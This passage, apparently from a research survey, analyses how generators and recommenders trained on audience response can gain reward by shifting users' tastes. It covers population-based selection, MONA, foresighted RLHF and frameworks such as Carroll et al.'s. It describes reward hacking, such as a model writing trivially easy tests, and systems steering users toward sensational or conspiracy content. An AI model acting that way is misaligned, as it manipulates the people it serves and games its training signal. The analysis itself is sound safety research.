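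The formula ignores the ends of the dial. From a starting taste of 0.3, this makes no practical difference at g = 0.5, but it does at g = 0.9, because taste soon gets close to the top, where moving it further gains nothing. The best first overshoot is then about 0.26. The generator's response is −0.01 in the first round and 0.03 in the second, while a generator that always matches taste would earn 0.06 each time, so the overshooting generator would score lower in a test that stopped after two rounds. Its response reaches 0.06 in the third round and later approaches 0.2. Its total discounted reward is 1.35, compared with 0.60 for the generator that always matches taste.

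The incentive is weaker when tastes return to their old level. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites psychological work on "hedonic adaptation", in which people return to a baseline opinion some time after a temporary change, and studies users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to let this happen. On the dial, if taste returns a fraction k of the way each round, only 1 − k of any shift remains in the next round, so g(1 − k) replaces g in the formula. At g = 0.9, a k of 0.5 cuts the overshoot from 0.45 to 0.04.

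With a weak pull (k = 0.05) and g = 0.5, the best overshoot is still 0.045, only slightly below 0.05. The overshoot accumulates until taste settles at 0.73, far above the original 0.3. So even a generator that discounts next round's reward by half can gain from moving its audience a long way, if the audience is slow to return to its original taste.

### A long work has a horizon of its own

An operator might try to avoid this by training on one work at a time, so that no work earns credit for how readers respond to the next. This sets g to zero for short works, but probably not for long ones. This is an inference from the model, and no experiment with real readers has tested it.

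Suppose a generator writes a five-chapter story and gets one reward at the end, equal to the sum of the reader's responses to the chapters. The dial now applies within the story. An overshoot in one chapter raises the response to every later chapter, so the best overshoot is ab/2 times the number of chapters left.

| Chapter | Reader's taste on arrival | Best setting | Response | Response if every chapter matches taste |
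|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.575 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.575 | 0.103 | 0.060 |
| 5 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.110 | 0.060 |
| Total | | | 0.375 | 0.300 |

The story earns a quarter more reward by shifting the reader's taste from 0.3 to 0.55, even if training counts only the reward from this one story. If nothing pulls taste back, the reader keeps the new taste after finishing. The incentive is stronger if readers rate the story only by how they feel about the last chapter. How they feel about the first four chapters then doesn't affect the rating, so the generator does best to set the dial to 1 in all four, which brings taste to 0.96 by the final chapter.

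Rewarding each chapter separately would remove the incentive to change the audience, provided that training gives a chapter no credit for the scores of later ones. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) trains a story-writing agent in roughly this way. The initial model writes nine chapters, the agent continues from a randomly chosen point, and its reward depends on three model judges' scores for the one new chapter. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) instead combines several reward models' scores for a whole long text. Both systems use models as judges, so neither generator has a human reader whose taste it could shift. The choice between rewarding single chapters and rewarding whole texts would matter once operators replaced the judges with audience response.

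Rewarding each chapter separately would make the writing worse, because training would again cut the slow chapters that prepare readers for later ones. Readers may want to be prepared, and whether changing readers this way is objectionable is a separate question from whether it increases the generator's reward.

The predicted-click remedy is also a poor fit for long works. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the prediction model on posts offered individually, so that its predictions don't include the effect of earlier posts. A news post makes sense alone, but few people could usefully rate chapter 12 without having read the first eleven, and reading those would already have changed them.

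### What weakens the incentive in practice

A generator that would gain by changing its audience can learn to do so only if it can detect the gain. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi et al., 2019) cites evidence that users' responsiveness to advertisements and to YouTube recommendations changes over months. One user may see 10,000 to 100,000 recommendations over the relevant period, so the lasting effect of any one of them is tiny compared with differences in immediate reward.

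In one example, a recommender chooses between "chocolate", which gets more engagement now but lowers satisfaction, and "kale", which gets less engagement now but raises satisfaction. The true long-run values of the two choices were close. When the researchers added noise to the satisfaction level and ran Q-learning ten times, its estimates for the two became indistinguishable at all but the highest levels of satisfaction, and the resulting policies were very poor. Noise hides profitable changes whether they help or harm users.

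Spotify's engineers had the same difficulty with real listeners. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) reports that, even in large randomized tests, the effects of large, persistent changes to recommendations are often impossible to distinguish from ordinary variation in behaviour. Measuring how a single recommendation affected a listener's behaviour over the next 60 days is much harder.

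On the dial, one overshoot of 0.05 raises later responses by 0.005. If individual responses had a standard deviation of 0.2, an experimenter would need about 25,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Holding the overshoot for ten rounds raises the difference to 0.05, and the experimenter would then need only about 250 people per group.

Mladenov and colleagues use this effect on purpose. Their method makes the recommender repeat each action several times in a row, so that the better action's advantage has time to build up. A long work such as a novel may do the same without anyone intending it, because it exposes its reader to one style for hours. If so, noise protects readers of novels less than it protects viewers of ten-second videos.

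Engineers can also deal with the noise by giving the system a model of how users change. Spotify's solution assumes that recommendations improve long-term satisfaction by forming listening habits with particular items. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes one model that predicts whether a user will briefly engage with an item and a "stickiness" model that predicts how strong the later habit will be. A recommendation then earns credit for the habit it is likely to create, so the system doesn't have to detect its effect on a 60-day total. Many listeners may be glad of the habit, but the system is rewarded for changing what they listen to, unlike a recommender trained only on the next click.

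The incentive is also weaker when many authors share an audience. Suppose a generator supplies a fraction s of what people read, and everyone else writes to match the audience's current taste. The generator's overshoot then moves taste only s times as far, and most of the later gain goes to other authors. The best overshoot is also multiplied by s, so at g = 0.9 a generator that supplies a tenth of what people read should overshoot by 0.045 instead of 0.45.

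Competition for users can have a similar effect. *Performative Power* (2022) studies how far a firm can steer its users, and proves that in a model where people always choose the firm that offers them more, two competing firms are enough to reduce each firm's power to zero. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, a firm with no such power can only optimize for existing conditions. The result requires the two services to be perfect substitutes, and personalization increases a firm's power. A generator that has learned what one person likes and writes for that person is hard to replace, and may supply most of what they read. In that case s is close to 1, and sharing the audience offers almost no protection.

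## Is it safer for training to ignore effects on later rounds?

An operator might hope to remove the incentive to change the audience by training each version only on the immediate response, since the best overshoot on the style dial is zero when training gives no weight to later reward (g = 0). Krueger and colleagues treat such short-sighted training as a way to hide the incentive, though they found that some training methods bring it back. Gauthier and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They blame short-sighted training for a failure of repeated RLHF, and their remedy makes the generator account for its effect on the next round.

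### Incentives that training hides

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

Suppose a recommender is scored on how well it predicts clicks, and some users are easier to predict than others. Driving away the unpredictable users would raise its accuracy, so it has an incentive to do so. That incentive stays hidden if training never connects a recommendation with the later change in the user base. Even if training reveals the incentive, the recommender may not learn to act on it, because the strategy is too hard to learn or another one scores higher. On the style dial, an audience with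 more sensational tastes gives higher responses whatever the value of g, so setting g to 0 hides the incentive without removing it.

A system trained to ignore its effects on later rounds can still change its audience by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive in this way to rewarding a system for keeping people's preferences fixed, since people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a convincing argument. But hiding the incentive is only safe for what Farquhar and colleagues call a *stable* state, one that accidental influence is unlikely to harm, and they describe proving stability as an open problem. An audience that never returns to its earlier taste would not be stable.

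### Two tests of short-sighted learners

A learner may ignore an incentive because it is too weak to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests" simple enough that any learner should pursue the incentive if it is revealed.

In one test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Its loss is the squared error, so the best guess for each is zero. But if its guess for the first number is above 0.5, the second number will be exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and makes the next round easier. A model fails the test if it gives up accuracy now for this later gain.

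The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. With g = 0 the agent should defect, because defecting always earns more in the current round. Cooperation counts as failure here because it represents a generator giving up reward now to change its audience and earn more later.

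Ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests. The results changed with *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At fixed intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, it often produced learners that failed, even though each was still trained with g = 0 and the same reward.

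Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection can reward what a learner achieves over several rounds, even if the learner's own training optimizes for only one. When they replaced population-based training with another outer loop that maximized total reward over an interval, the new setup failed only if the interval was longer than one round.

Selection can also favour cooperators when it is based on a single round. An agent that is cooperating now has probably cooperated before, so it tends to get 0, while a habitual defector gets −½. The same correlation can mislead a learner without any selection. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning with g = 0 learned to cooperate most of the time. This required an artificial start, with a false memory of a bad defection and an initial state that rewarded the first move as if the agent had just cooperated. Without that start, it always learned to defect. Setting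 g to 0 is therefore not quite a guarantee, but selection seems the more practical concern.

### Selection among recommenders

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article the next user would click on and put one article at the top. If the user liked the top article, more users of the same type came back. Showing the article also made that type more interested in its topic. The rate constant was 0.03 for the change in how many users came back and 0.003 for the change in their interests.

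The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training. Selection took place every ten steps and was based only on prediction accuracy. Population-based training made accuracy rise faster, but it also made the user base and users' interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. One type of user usually came to dominate the user base within a few hundred steps.

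More accurate recommenders might change users more for other reasons, so the researchers also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Selection caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy, no extra change below 60%, and less change at low accuracy. A weak system could therefore pass a check that a stronger system trained in the same way would fail.

The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so it can't show how easily real readers change. It does support the narrower claim that selecting for accuracy can increase a system's influence on its users. This effect appeared only when the user types were about equally common at first and the user base changed faster than people's interests did. The results might differ for an audience whose members stay the same while their tastes change.

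### Selection among generators

An operator can create the same outer loop without population-based training by training each version of a generator only on immediate response, then looking at several weeks of retention to decide which version to keep. The applications to generators that follow are inferences from the models, and nobody has tested them on a deployed generator.

Suppose three versions of the style-dial generator write for separate audiences, and nothing pulls taste back to its original level. One version matches its audience's taste exactly. Another always aims 0.05 too low and the third always aims 0.05 too high, perhaps because of random differences in training.

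| Bias | Response in the first round | Taste after ten rounds | Response after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.0575 | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
| 0 | 0.0600 | 0.30 | 0.0600 |
| +0.05 | 0.0575 | 0.55 | 0.1075 |

A one-round test favours the unbiased version, while a ten-round test favours the version that made its audience's taste more sensational. No version was trained to change taste, but if the operator makes new variants of the winner and repeats the ten-round test, selection will favour a still larger bias toward sensational content, until taste nears the top of the scale.

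Long tests have legitimate uses, since a version that wins readers with gimmicks may look good after a day and bad after a month. But retention over a month mixes readers' considered judgement of the works with the works' effect on them.

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which rotates the learners among separate copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward now for a later gain, the next learner receives that gain. If the three generators rotate among their three audiences every round, and each correctly judges the audience it meets, the unbiased version averages about 0.062 over a full rotation and the upward-biased one about 0.054, so the unbiased version now wins the long test.

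Context swapping brought behaviour close to that of ordinary learners in both unit tests, except in small populations with very short intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, it did not noticeably reduce the changes in users when combined with population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the simulated audiences grew apart, so a recommender suited to one no longer suited the next.

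A personalized generator would probably have the same difficulty, because a version that has spent a month learning what one reader likes can't be judged fairly on a different reader. Rotation also removes only the *relative* advantage of changing taste. If every version has the same upward bias, the tastes of all the audiences still shift.

### Planning ahead without rewarding outcomes

Short-sighted training has a cost for long works, because it cuts slow chapters that make later ones better. A method from Google DeepMind could recover some of this foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent with g = 0 but add an overseer's forecast of how useful each action will be later:

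reward = immediate reward + forecast of later usefulness.

The forecast must not use the action's actual consequences. In one experiment, a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests. When trained with MONA instead, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on a separate, high-quality set.

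For a novel, the overseer could be an editor who judges whether a slow chapter will help later chapters. Training would then reward the generator for preparing readers in ways the editor understands and approves of, but not for discovering its own ways of changing them. It could still reward the generator for misleading the editor. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that MONA cannot prevent misbehaviour that is rewarded within a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear.

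The editor's judgment should be independent of outcomes because, in one case in MONA's experiments where approval depends on them, the agent can learn harmful multi-step strategies despite its short-sighted training. An editor who learned from retention figures which chapters to approve would cause the same problem as an operator who chose versions by retention.

### What short-sighted RLHF leaves out

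Gauthier and colleagues study a loop with two models. The generator has parameters θ, and the reward model has parameters φ. The generator's objective J(θ, φ) is its average predicted reward minus the usual KL penalty. After the generator changes, the operator refits the reward model to judgements of the new outputs, which gives φ*(θ). The objective that allows for this refit is

F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)).

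A small change in θ affects F in two ways, so the chain rule gives

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ).

The term ∂J/∂θ is the ordinary policy gradient, and the other is the *parameter-steering gradient*, which standard RLHF leaves out.

To calculate dφ*/dθ, let L be the reward model's training loss. After a full fit, the gradient of L with respect to φ is zero. A change in the generator changes the training data, so φ must move until the gradient is zero again. This requires

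dφ*/dθ = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂φ∂θ.

The last factor measures how strongly the new data push on the reward model. The inverse measures how far the reward model moves in response. The reward model moves less if its loss is sharply curved.

Gauthier and colleagues also express the steering term as an addition to each work's reward. A work's *effective reward* is its predicted reward plus the rate at which the generator's average predicted reward would rise as that work gained weight in the reward model's training data. Training an ordinary policy on this effective reward is equivalent to following the full gradient.

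The failure of short-sighted RLHF has been called *alignment collapse*. A generator cannot distinguish works that people really like from works that the reward model overrates, so it makes more of both. People's judgements of the overrated works may correct those works' scores, but by then the generator is making other works that the reward model overrates. If the reward model is too simple to represent what people want, refitting it may never remove the errors.

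In one simulation, each output is a list of 50 numbers, and only the first three matter to people. The reward model is a weighted sum of the numbers, while true utility rises to a peak and then falls. Standard RLHF increasingly used the other 47 numbers, which raised the predicted reward while true utility fell. Including the steering term brought the generator close to the true optimum.

A second simulation used a neural network as the reward model. Collapse was severe when each of its two layers had 32 units, but it largely disappeared with 256 units per layer. Keeping all earlier training data also brought standard RLHF close to the optimum, but keeping only the last 500 examples did not reliably help. Foresight was therefore one of several remedies in this setting.

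### Which way the remedy pushes

The remedy, *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO), adds the steering term back to the objective. Gauthier and colleagues often call it a penalty, but it can be positive or negative. For ratings, their simplified version changes a work's reward in proportion to

−(predicted reward − true utility) × size of the reward model's gradient squared.

An overrated work therefore loses reward, and an underrated work gains some. Adding an underrated work to the training data would raise its later score, so FPO rewards the generator for producing it. This encourages the generator to influence its reward model in any way that will raise later predicted reward.

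The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss curves upwards everywhere. In the neural-network simulation, this was false at all 81 points checked. Even so, the simplified correction usually pointed in nearly the same direction as the one calculated with the full curvature. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.956, where 1 means identical directions.

In practice nobody knows the true utility, so the researchers developed a *lookahead* version that uses the change in the reward model's predictions between two successive updates. If an update lowers the reward model's estimate of a work relative to a reference answer, the method treats the work as having been overrated, and if the estimate rises, as underrated. These judgments matched the sign of the true error in about 93% of the cases they checked.

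They tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. In each of 500 rounds, the model wrote eight answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. A frozen copy of the same model stood in for human judges. After training, another language model compared the answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Compared with standard RLHF | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins among decided cases |
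|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with access to the simulated judge | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The larger improvement required information that an operator would not normally have. The lookahead version's advantage was statistically significant on ordinary factual questions but not on the 59 adversarial ones, where it won 21 comparisons and lost 17. All three models scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The researchers trained with a single random seed, so they can't tell how much the results would vary if they repeated the experiment.

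The sign of the penalty seems to matter. A simpler variant penalized every work with a large reward-model gradient, whether the work was overrated or underrated. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, this variant won 140 comparisons against standard RLHF and lost 135, while a version with the correct sign won 188 and lost 144.

### Correcting an estimate or changing an audience

These results don't contradict those of Krueger and colleagues, because Gauthier and colleagues hold true human utility constant. In their language-model experiment, the judge is frozen, so the text it reads cannot change its preferences. Only the *estimate* of utility can change, so anticipating that change can help the generator avoid errors. If the audience's taste changes instead, a term of the same form rewards the generator for changing people's taste. This explanation is an inference from the two papers, which do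 not test it.

For example, suppose the operator fits a reward model to predict ratings, using squared error, and the model includes a constant that can take any value. After fitting, the model's average prediction for the generator's works equals their average actual rating, because otherwise changing the constant would improve the fit. F(θ) is therefore the average rating people actually give, minus the KL penalty.

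If taste is fixed, maximizing F means finding works that people already like, even if the reward model describes individual works badly. If taste depends on θ and the operator refits after people have adapted, the ratings come from the changed audience. Apart from the KL penalty, maximizing F then leads to the performative optimum, including any steering of the audience's taste. Gauthier and colleagues compare the outcome of short-sighted RLHF to the stable but suboptimal policies in performative reinforcement learning.

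An operator may not be able to tell these cases apart. Suppose audience A has a fixed taste and always likes stories at 0.5 best. Its response to a story at x is

0.03 + 0.1x − 0.25(x − 0.3)².

Audience B is the usual style-dial audience, whose preference was 0.3 before any exposure and moves halfway towards whatever it sees. Each version writes all its stories at one setting, and the operator measures the response after people have had time to adapt.

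| Setting | Response from either audience | Level A likes best | Level B likes best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.030 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Suppose the reward model uses the ordinary dial formula and estimates only the preferred level, choosing the value nearest the current setting when two values fit. Its estimates are correct for audience B, but for audience A they misrepresent a broad preference around 0.5 as a sharper one that moves. Because the estimates are the same for both audiences, short-sighted retraining settles at 0.3 in both cases.

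At 0.3 the ordinary gradient is zero, while the steering gradient is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which pushes the setting up. With foresight, the generator ends at 0.5 for either audience. For A, this corrects the reward model's error and gives people what they already wanted. For B, it moves the preferred level from 0.3 to 0.4, which raises the response. The data and the steering gradient are the same for both audiences. A mix of stories at different settings in the same round could distinguish the two cases, but a generator that has narrowed to one style doesn't produce that mix.

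Lookahead FPO would make the same mistake. When B's taste is 0.3, a story at 0.5 gets a response 0.04 lower than a story at 0.3. Exposure to stories at 0.5 moves B's taste to 0.4, and the two stories then get equal responses. The reward model's estimate for the story at 0.5 rises relative to its estimate for the story at 0.3, and lookahead FPO uses this rise as if it corrected an earlier underestimate. The method therefore gives a bonus to the kind of story that changed the audience, even though the earlier estimate was correct when the operator made it.

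This suggests that an operator who is unsure what is changing should try to correct the reward model without giving the generator foresight. A larger reward model and a longer record of judgements both helped in Gauthier and colleagues' simulations, and neither rewards a generator for changing its audience. But when tastes change for outside reasons, the old judgements in a longer record slow the reward model's response to new ones.

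Foresight would be less risky if the ratings came only from people who had never used the generator. The generator could not have directly changed their taste, so a change in the reward model would be more likely to reflect a corrected error. But newcomers can't usefully rate the later parts of a series, and their ratings wouldn't reflect changes of taste that the generator didn't cause. Rewarding predicted clicks has the same drawbacks.

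## Which changes of taste count as tampering?

The generator with foresight moved audience B's taste from 0.3 to 0.4, and the operator can't tell from its data whether anyone should object. Suppose the dial set the difficulty of poems instead of the sensationalism of stories. Readers like poems near the level they can follow, harder poems raise that level, and people who can follow hard poems respond more to poetry in general. The formulas and numbers could all be the same as for the stories. Most people would call the change in the poetry readers education, but they would worry about a story reader who had come to need constant shocks.

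Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering doesn't separate the two cases either. It counts a generator as tampering if it teaches people to enjoy difficult poetry because they will respond more later, but not if it drifts into sensationalism through a small bias. The definition concerns how training produced the change, so judging whether the change is objectionable requires a standard from outside the model.

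### Bob and Diana

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a decision process in which the reward function can change. A person's *cognitive state* includes their preferences, beliefs and mood, and each state has its own reward function. The system's actions can change the person's state. Each reward function also scores actions taken in other states, so people can have views now about how a system should treat them after they have changed.

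In one example, a system can either show a user named Bob conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it.

| Who judges | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him this content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but once he is one, he wants the system always to show it. Carroll and colleagues call such a process *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

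The same numbers also fit a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged when she is tired, but once energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would side with the energized Diana and with the natural Bob, but no rule that uses only the mathematical structure can side with both.

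One could reply that a fuller description would distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that anyone could elicit everything morally relevant from people and express it as rewards.

### Why scoring each moment favours influence

A natural proposal is to score each action by the reward function the person has at the time. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximize clicks does roughly this. Over two steps, showing Bob conspiracy content scores −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the best policy under this scoring is to convert him to conspiracy content.

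Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions, assuming that nothing is random and that a change from the first to the second cannot be undone. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then every optimal policy causes the change when the horizon is long enough. Bob's initial objection counts only once, while the gain recurs at every step, so a stronger objection would only lengthen the horizon needed.

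The result can even go against what the person wants in both states. Suppose someone scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before a change, and at 25 and 20 after it. The person prefers inaction by 5 points in both states, but maximizing the total score means using influence at every step except the last, because the changed person scores both options 20 points higher. The bm term in the style dial creates the same problem, since it makes audiences with more sensational tastes respond more to every story.

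Defenders of this objective can say that the total is right if the individual scores are, and that natural Bob should have given a larger negative score if he objected that strongly. This assumes that scores from different states share a common scale. The conspiracy theorist could also raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

### Why the original taste can lock people in

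Scoring everything by Bob's initial reward function protects him if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories and converts him again if he loses interest. Updating the reward model from time to time may not help, because Bob would confirm that he wants more conspiracy theories.

Maximizing this objective can also lead people away from the taste it is meant to satisfy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that maximized his initial reward would turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him, although he would then score each step at −10.

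### What a shorter horizon changes

Shortening the horizon removes some kinds of influence, because they take more steps than the horizon covers. It also weakens the incentive for slow influence, since there is less time for later gains to make up for the reward lost early on. However, it can also leave out later losses that would have discouraged influence. Clickbait brings more reward at once but makes users distrust later recommendations, so in Carroll and colleagues' example, a system with a one-step horizon chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon chooses ordinary news. But a longer horizon might reward building addictive habits, so no horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

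A system can also have a longer horizon than it appears to. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. It chooses one video at a time, but its predictions include what happens after each choice. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly deploying this recommender and refitting its predictions is a form of reinforcement learning, which finds the best policy for the whole session if the predictions are accurate enough. The same would presumably hold for a generator that chose each chapter by predicted total reading time.

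### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. "Inaction" means what would have happened without the system's influence.

| Objective | How it scores an action | Main tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's taste at that moment | Permits bad influence if it raises later scores |
| Final reward | By the taste the person ends up with | Permits almost any influence that people approve of afterwards |
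| Initial reward | By the taste the person started with | Locks in the starting taste, and can still permit bad influence |
| Natural shifts reward | By the tastes the person would have had under inaction | Permits some bad influence, and gives no credit for improving on those tastes |
| Constrained real-time reward | By taste at that moment, but taste must develop as it would under inaction | Forbids all influence, and often any useful action |
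| Myopic reward | By current taste, one step at a time | Permits bad influence that pays immediately |
| Privileged reward | By one taste that the designer considers correct | Can permit bad influence, depending on the taste chosen |
| ParetoUD | By every taste the person could have; each must rate the policy at least as good as inaction | Forbids nearly all influence |

ParetoUD, short for "Pareto-unambiguously desirable", permits some influence. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. For Bob and Diana, ParetoUD allows only inaction.

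Ordinary RLHF resembles final reward because people judge a response after reading it. A rating at the end of a novel is a clearer case because the novel may already have changed the reader who gives it.

Three of these objectives give different reasons for accepting or rejecting the style-dial optimum. At that optimum, the dial is set to 0.5 and the stories move taste from 0.3 to 0.4. The alternative is to leave the dial at 0.3.

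- **Initial reward** rejects the move. The unexposed audience gives a story at 0.5 a response of 0.02, compared with 0.06 for a story at 0.3.
- **Real-time reward** accepts it if the horizon is long enough. If taste takes one round to adapt, the move costs 0.04 in the first round and gains 0.01 in each later one. It breaks even after five rounds and is ahead from the sixth.
- **ParetoUD** rejects it if inaction means leaving the dial at 0.3. The unexposed audience likes stories at that level best, so it would veto any other fixed setting, however much later audiences enjoyed it.

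The audience at 0.4 does not prefer the new stories either, since it responds equally to stories at 0.3 and 0.5. Response is higher at the optimum only because the audience responds more to everything, which outweighs a slightly worse fit.

### The taste people had or the taste they acquired

The unexposed taste is useful as a standard because the generator could not have shaped it to improve its own score. But it isn't neutral, since advertisers, schools and other writers have already shaped it. Using it as the standard also puts any work that people must learn to enjoy at a disadvantage, and someone who has never managed to read a difficult poem is poorly placed to judge what reading one is like.

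People often refine their judgement with experience, which is a reason to prefer the acquired taste, but their later approval may itself be an effect of the influence. With the more impressionable audience (a = 0.8), the optimal generator earned a response of 0.152. Once changed, that audience would give a story at the old setting −0.142. It now strongly approves of the change, but since it was also easier to move, its approval is hardly evidence that the change was good for it.

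Protecting the original taste can also go too far, which is why Krueger and colleagues often prefer a system with no incentive to change people to one with an incentive to keep them unchanged. Suppose fashion raises the dial audience's unexposed taste from 0.3 to 0.5. A generator that followed the audience would get a response of 0.10. One rewarded for keeping taste at 0.3 would have to write at 0.1 to pull people back, and would get a response of only 0.02. It would be influencing its audience to prevent change. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* describes a single problem of ensuring that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones.

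Krueger and colleagues also argue that a system's influence on its own data is not bad in itself. A good collision alarm makes its own predictions false by getting drivers to brake, which is its purpose. The comparison is less helpful for stories because readers may disagree about what a story should do to them, whereas people agree that they want fewer crashes.

### Judging the means

Other researchers look at how a change came about. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts rational persuasion, which lets people reflect on reasons and evidence, with manipulation, which deliberately bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. This distinction suits fiction less well than it suits an advertisement that makes claims about a product, because suspense and rhythm affect readers without offering them reasons, in good novels as well as bad ones. It is also unclear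 what "deliberately" would mean for a generator that learned a technique from ratings.

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots, offers a test that is easier to apply to stories. Influence may be acceptable when it serves the person's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. Giving a reader harder poems could meet all three conditions if they asked for help with difficult poetry and knew the poems would get harder, but making their stories more shocking without notice would not. The test still requires finding out people's goals, which may also change.

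The same difficulty arises when people's moral judgements change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that whether training should follow the change depends on its cause. Later answers deserve more weight if people have gradually formed clearer views, but if the answers vary at random, training should be robust to the noise instead.

### Whether the person would endorse the change

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, or what people want, and second-order desires, or what they want to want. Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they learn mainly from behaviour, which is a poor guide to what people want to want. A reader may click on shocking stories and still wish to be less drawn to them.

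By this standard, the reader of difficult poetry and the reader who needs shocks may differ even though their responses follow the same formula. The formula leaves out endorsement because the training signal does not record it. But endorsement can also change. In one of Brown's examples, a lawyer comes to want to be a painter only after a colleague asks about her career. Brown thinks recommendations can similarly help people understand themselves, especially if users can control them and see the reasons for them. A generator could therefore help form the desires by which people later judge it.

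Asking people beforehand whether they want a change in taste would avoid some of this circularity. Carroll and colleagues note that their reward functions capture views about influence only indirectly, and suggest having the functions score changes from one state to another. An operator could then record whether a reader wants to become someone who enjoys difficult poems, separately from how much the reader enjoys them now. People's answers would be least reliable for changes they can't yet imagine.

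### Limits instead of a single verdict

Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply directly to Carroll and colleagues in *Constructive Alignment*. They consider ParetoUD so conservative that it would often recommend doing nothing, and they regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable. Their system would pursue an estimate of the person's well-being within limits. It should avoid creating conflict between immediate wants and deeper values or making factual errors worse. The person should be able to endorse the outcome at the end, and the system should keep their options open when their preferences are uncertain.

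Another limit, *bounded influence*, compares the person's preferences with those expected under a baseline policy. It caps both the difference at each moment and the sum of the differences over time. As written, the momentary cap limits the distance from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran intend it to limit the speed of change. The sum also keeps growing after taste has stopped changing, so on the dial, a steady difference of 0.1 would use up a total allowance of 1 in ten rounds.

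Each of these limits partly makes up for the weaknesses of the others. Endorsement at the end has the same weakness as final reward, because the influence may have won over the person giving it, so much of the protection has to come from the caps. Another 2026 paper, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, moves the question from one user to a population, where averages can hide large changes. A cap on the average shift would treat an audience in which everyone moved by 0.1 the same as one in which half moved by 0.2 and the rest didn't move.

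Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the size of the caps and the choice of baseline are partly moral decisions. They suggest that in education the right baseline may be a human tutor rather than no intervention. If a generator moves a poetry reader's taste from 0.3 to 0.4, its influence is 0.1 compared with leaving the reader alone, but zero compared with a good teacher who would have made the same change.

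## What has been observed in models trained on audience response?

The best-documented generators trained on audience response write advertisements, where clicks provide a steady, easily collected training signal. Meta and Alibaba have published large live tests of them. Other researchers have used simulated audiences to study what else a model learns when trained to please people, and Meta has retrained chatbots on conversations with real users. Most of these efforts increased the response they targeted. Whether they also changed people's preferences depends on what each study held fixed.

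### Advertisements trained on clicks

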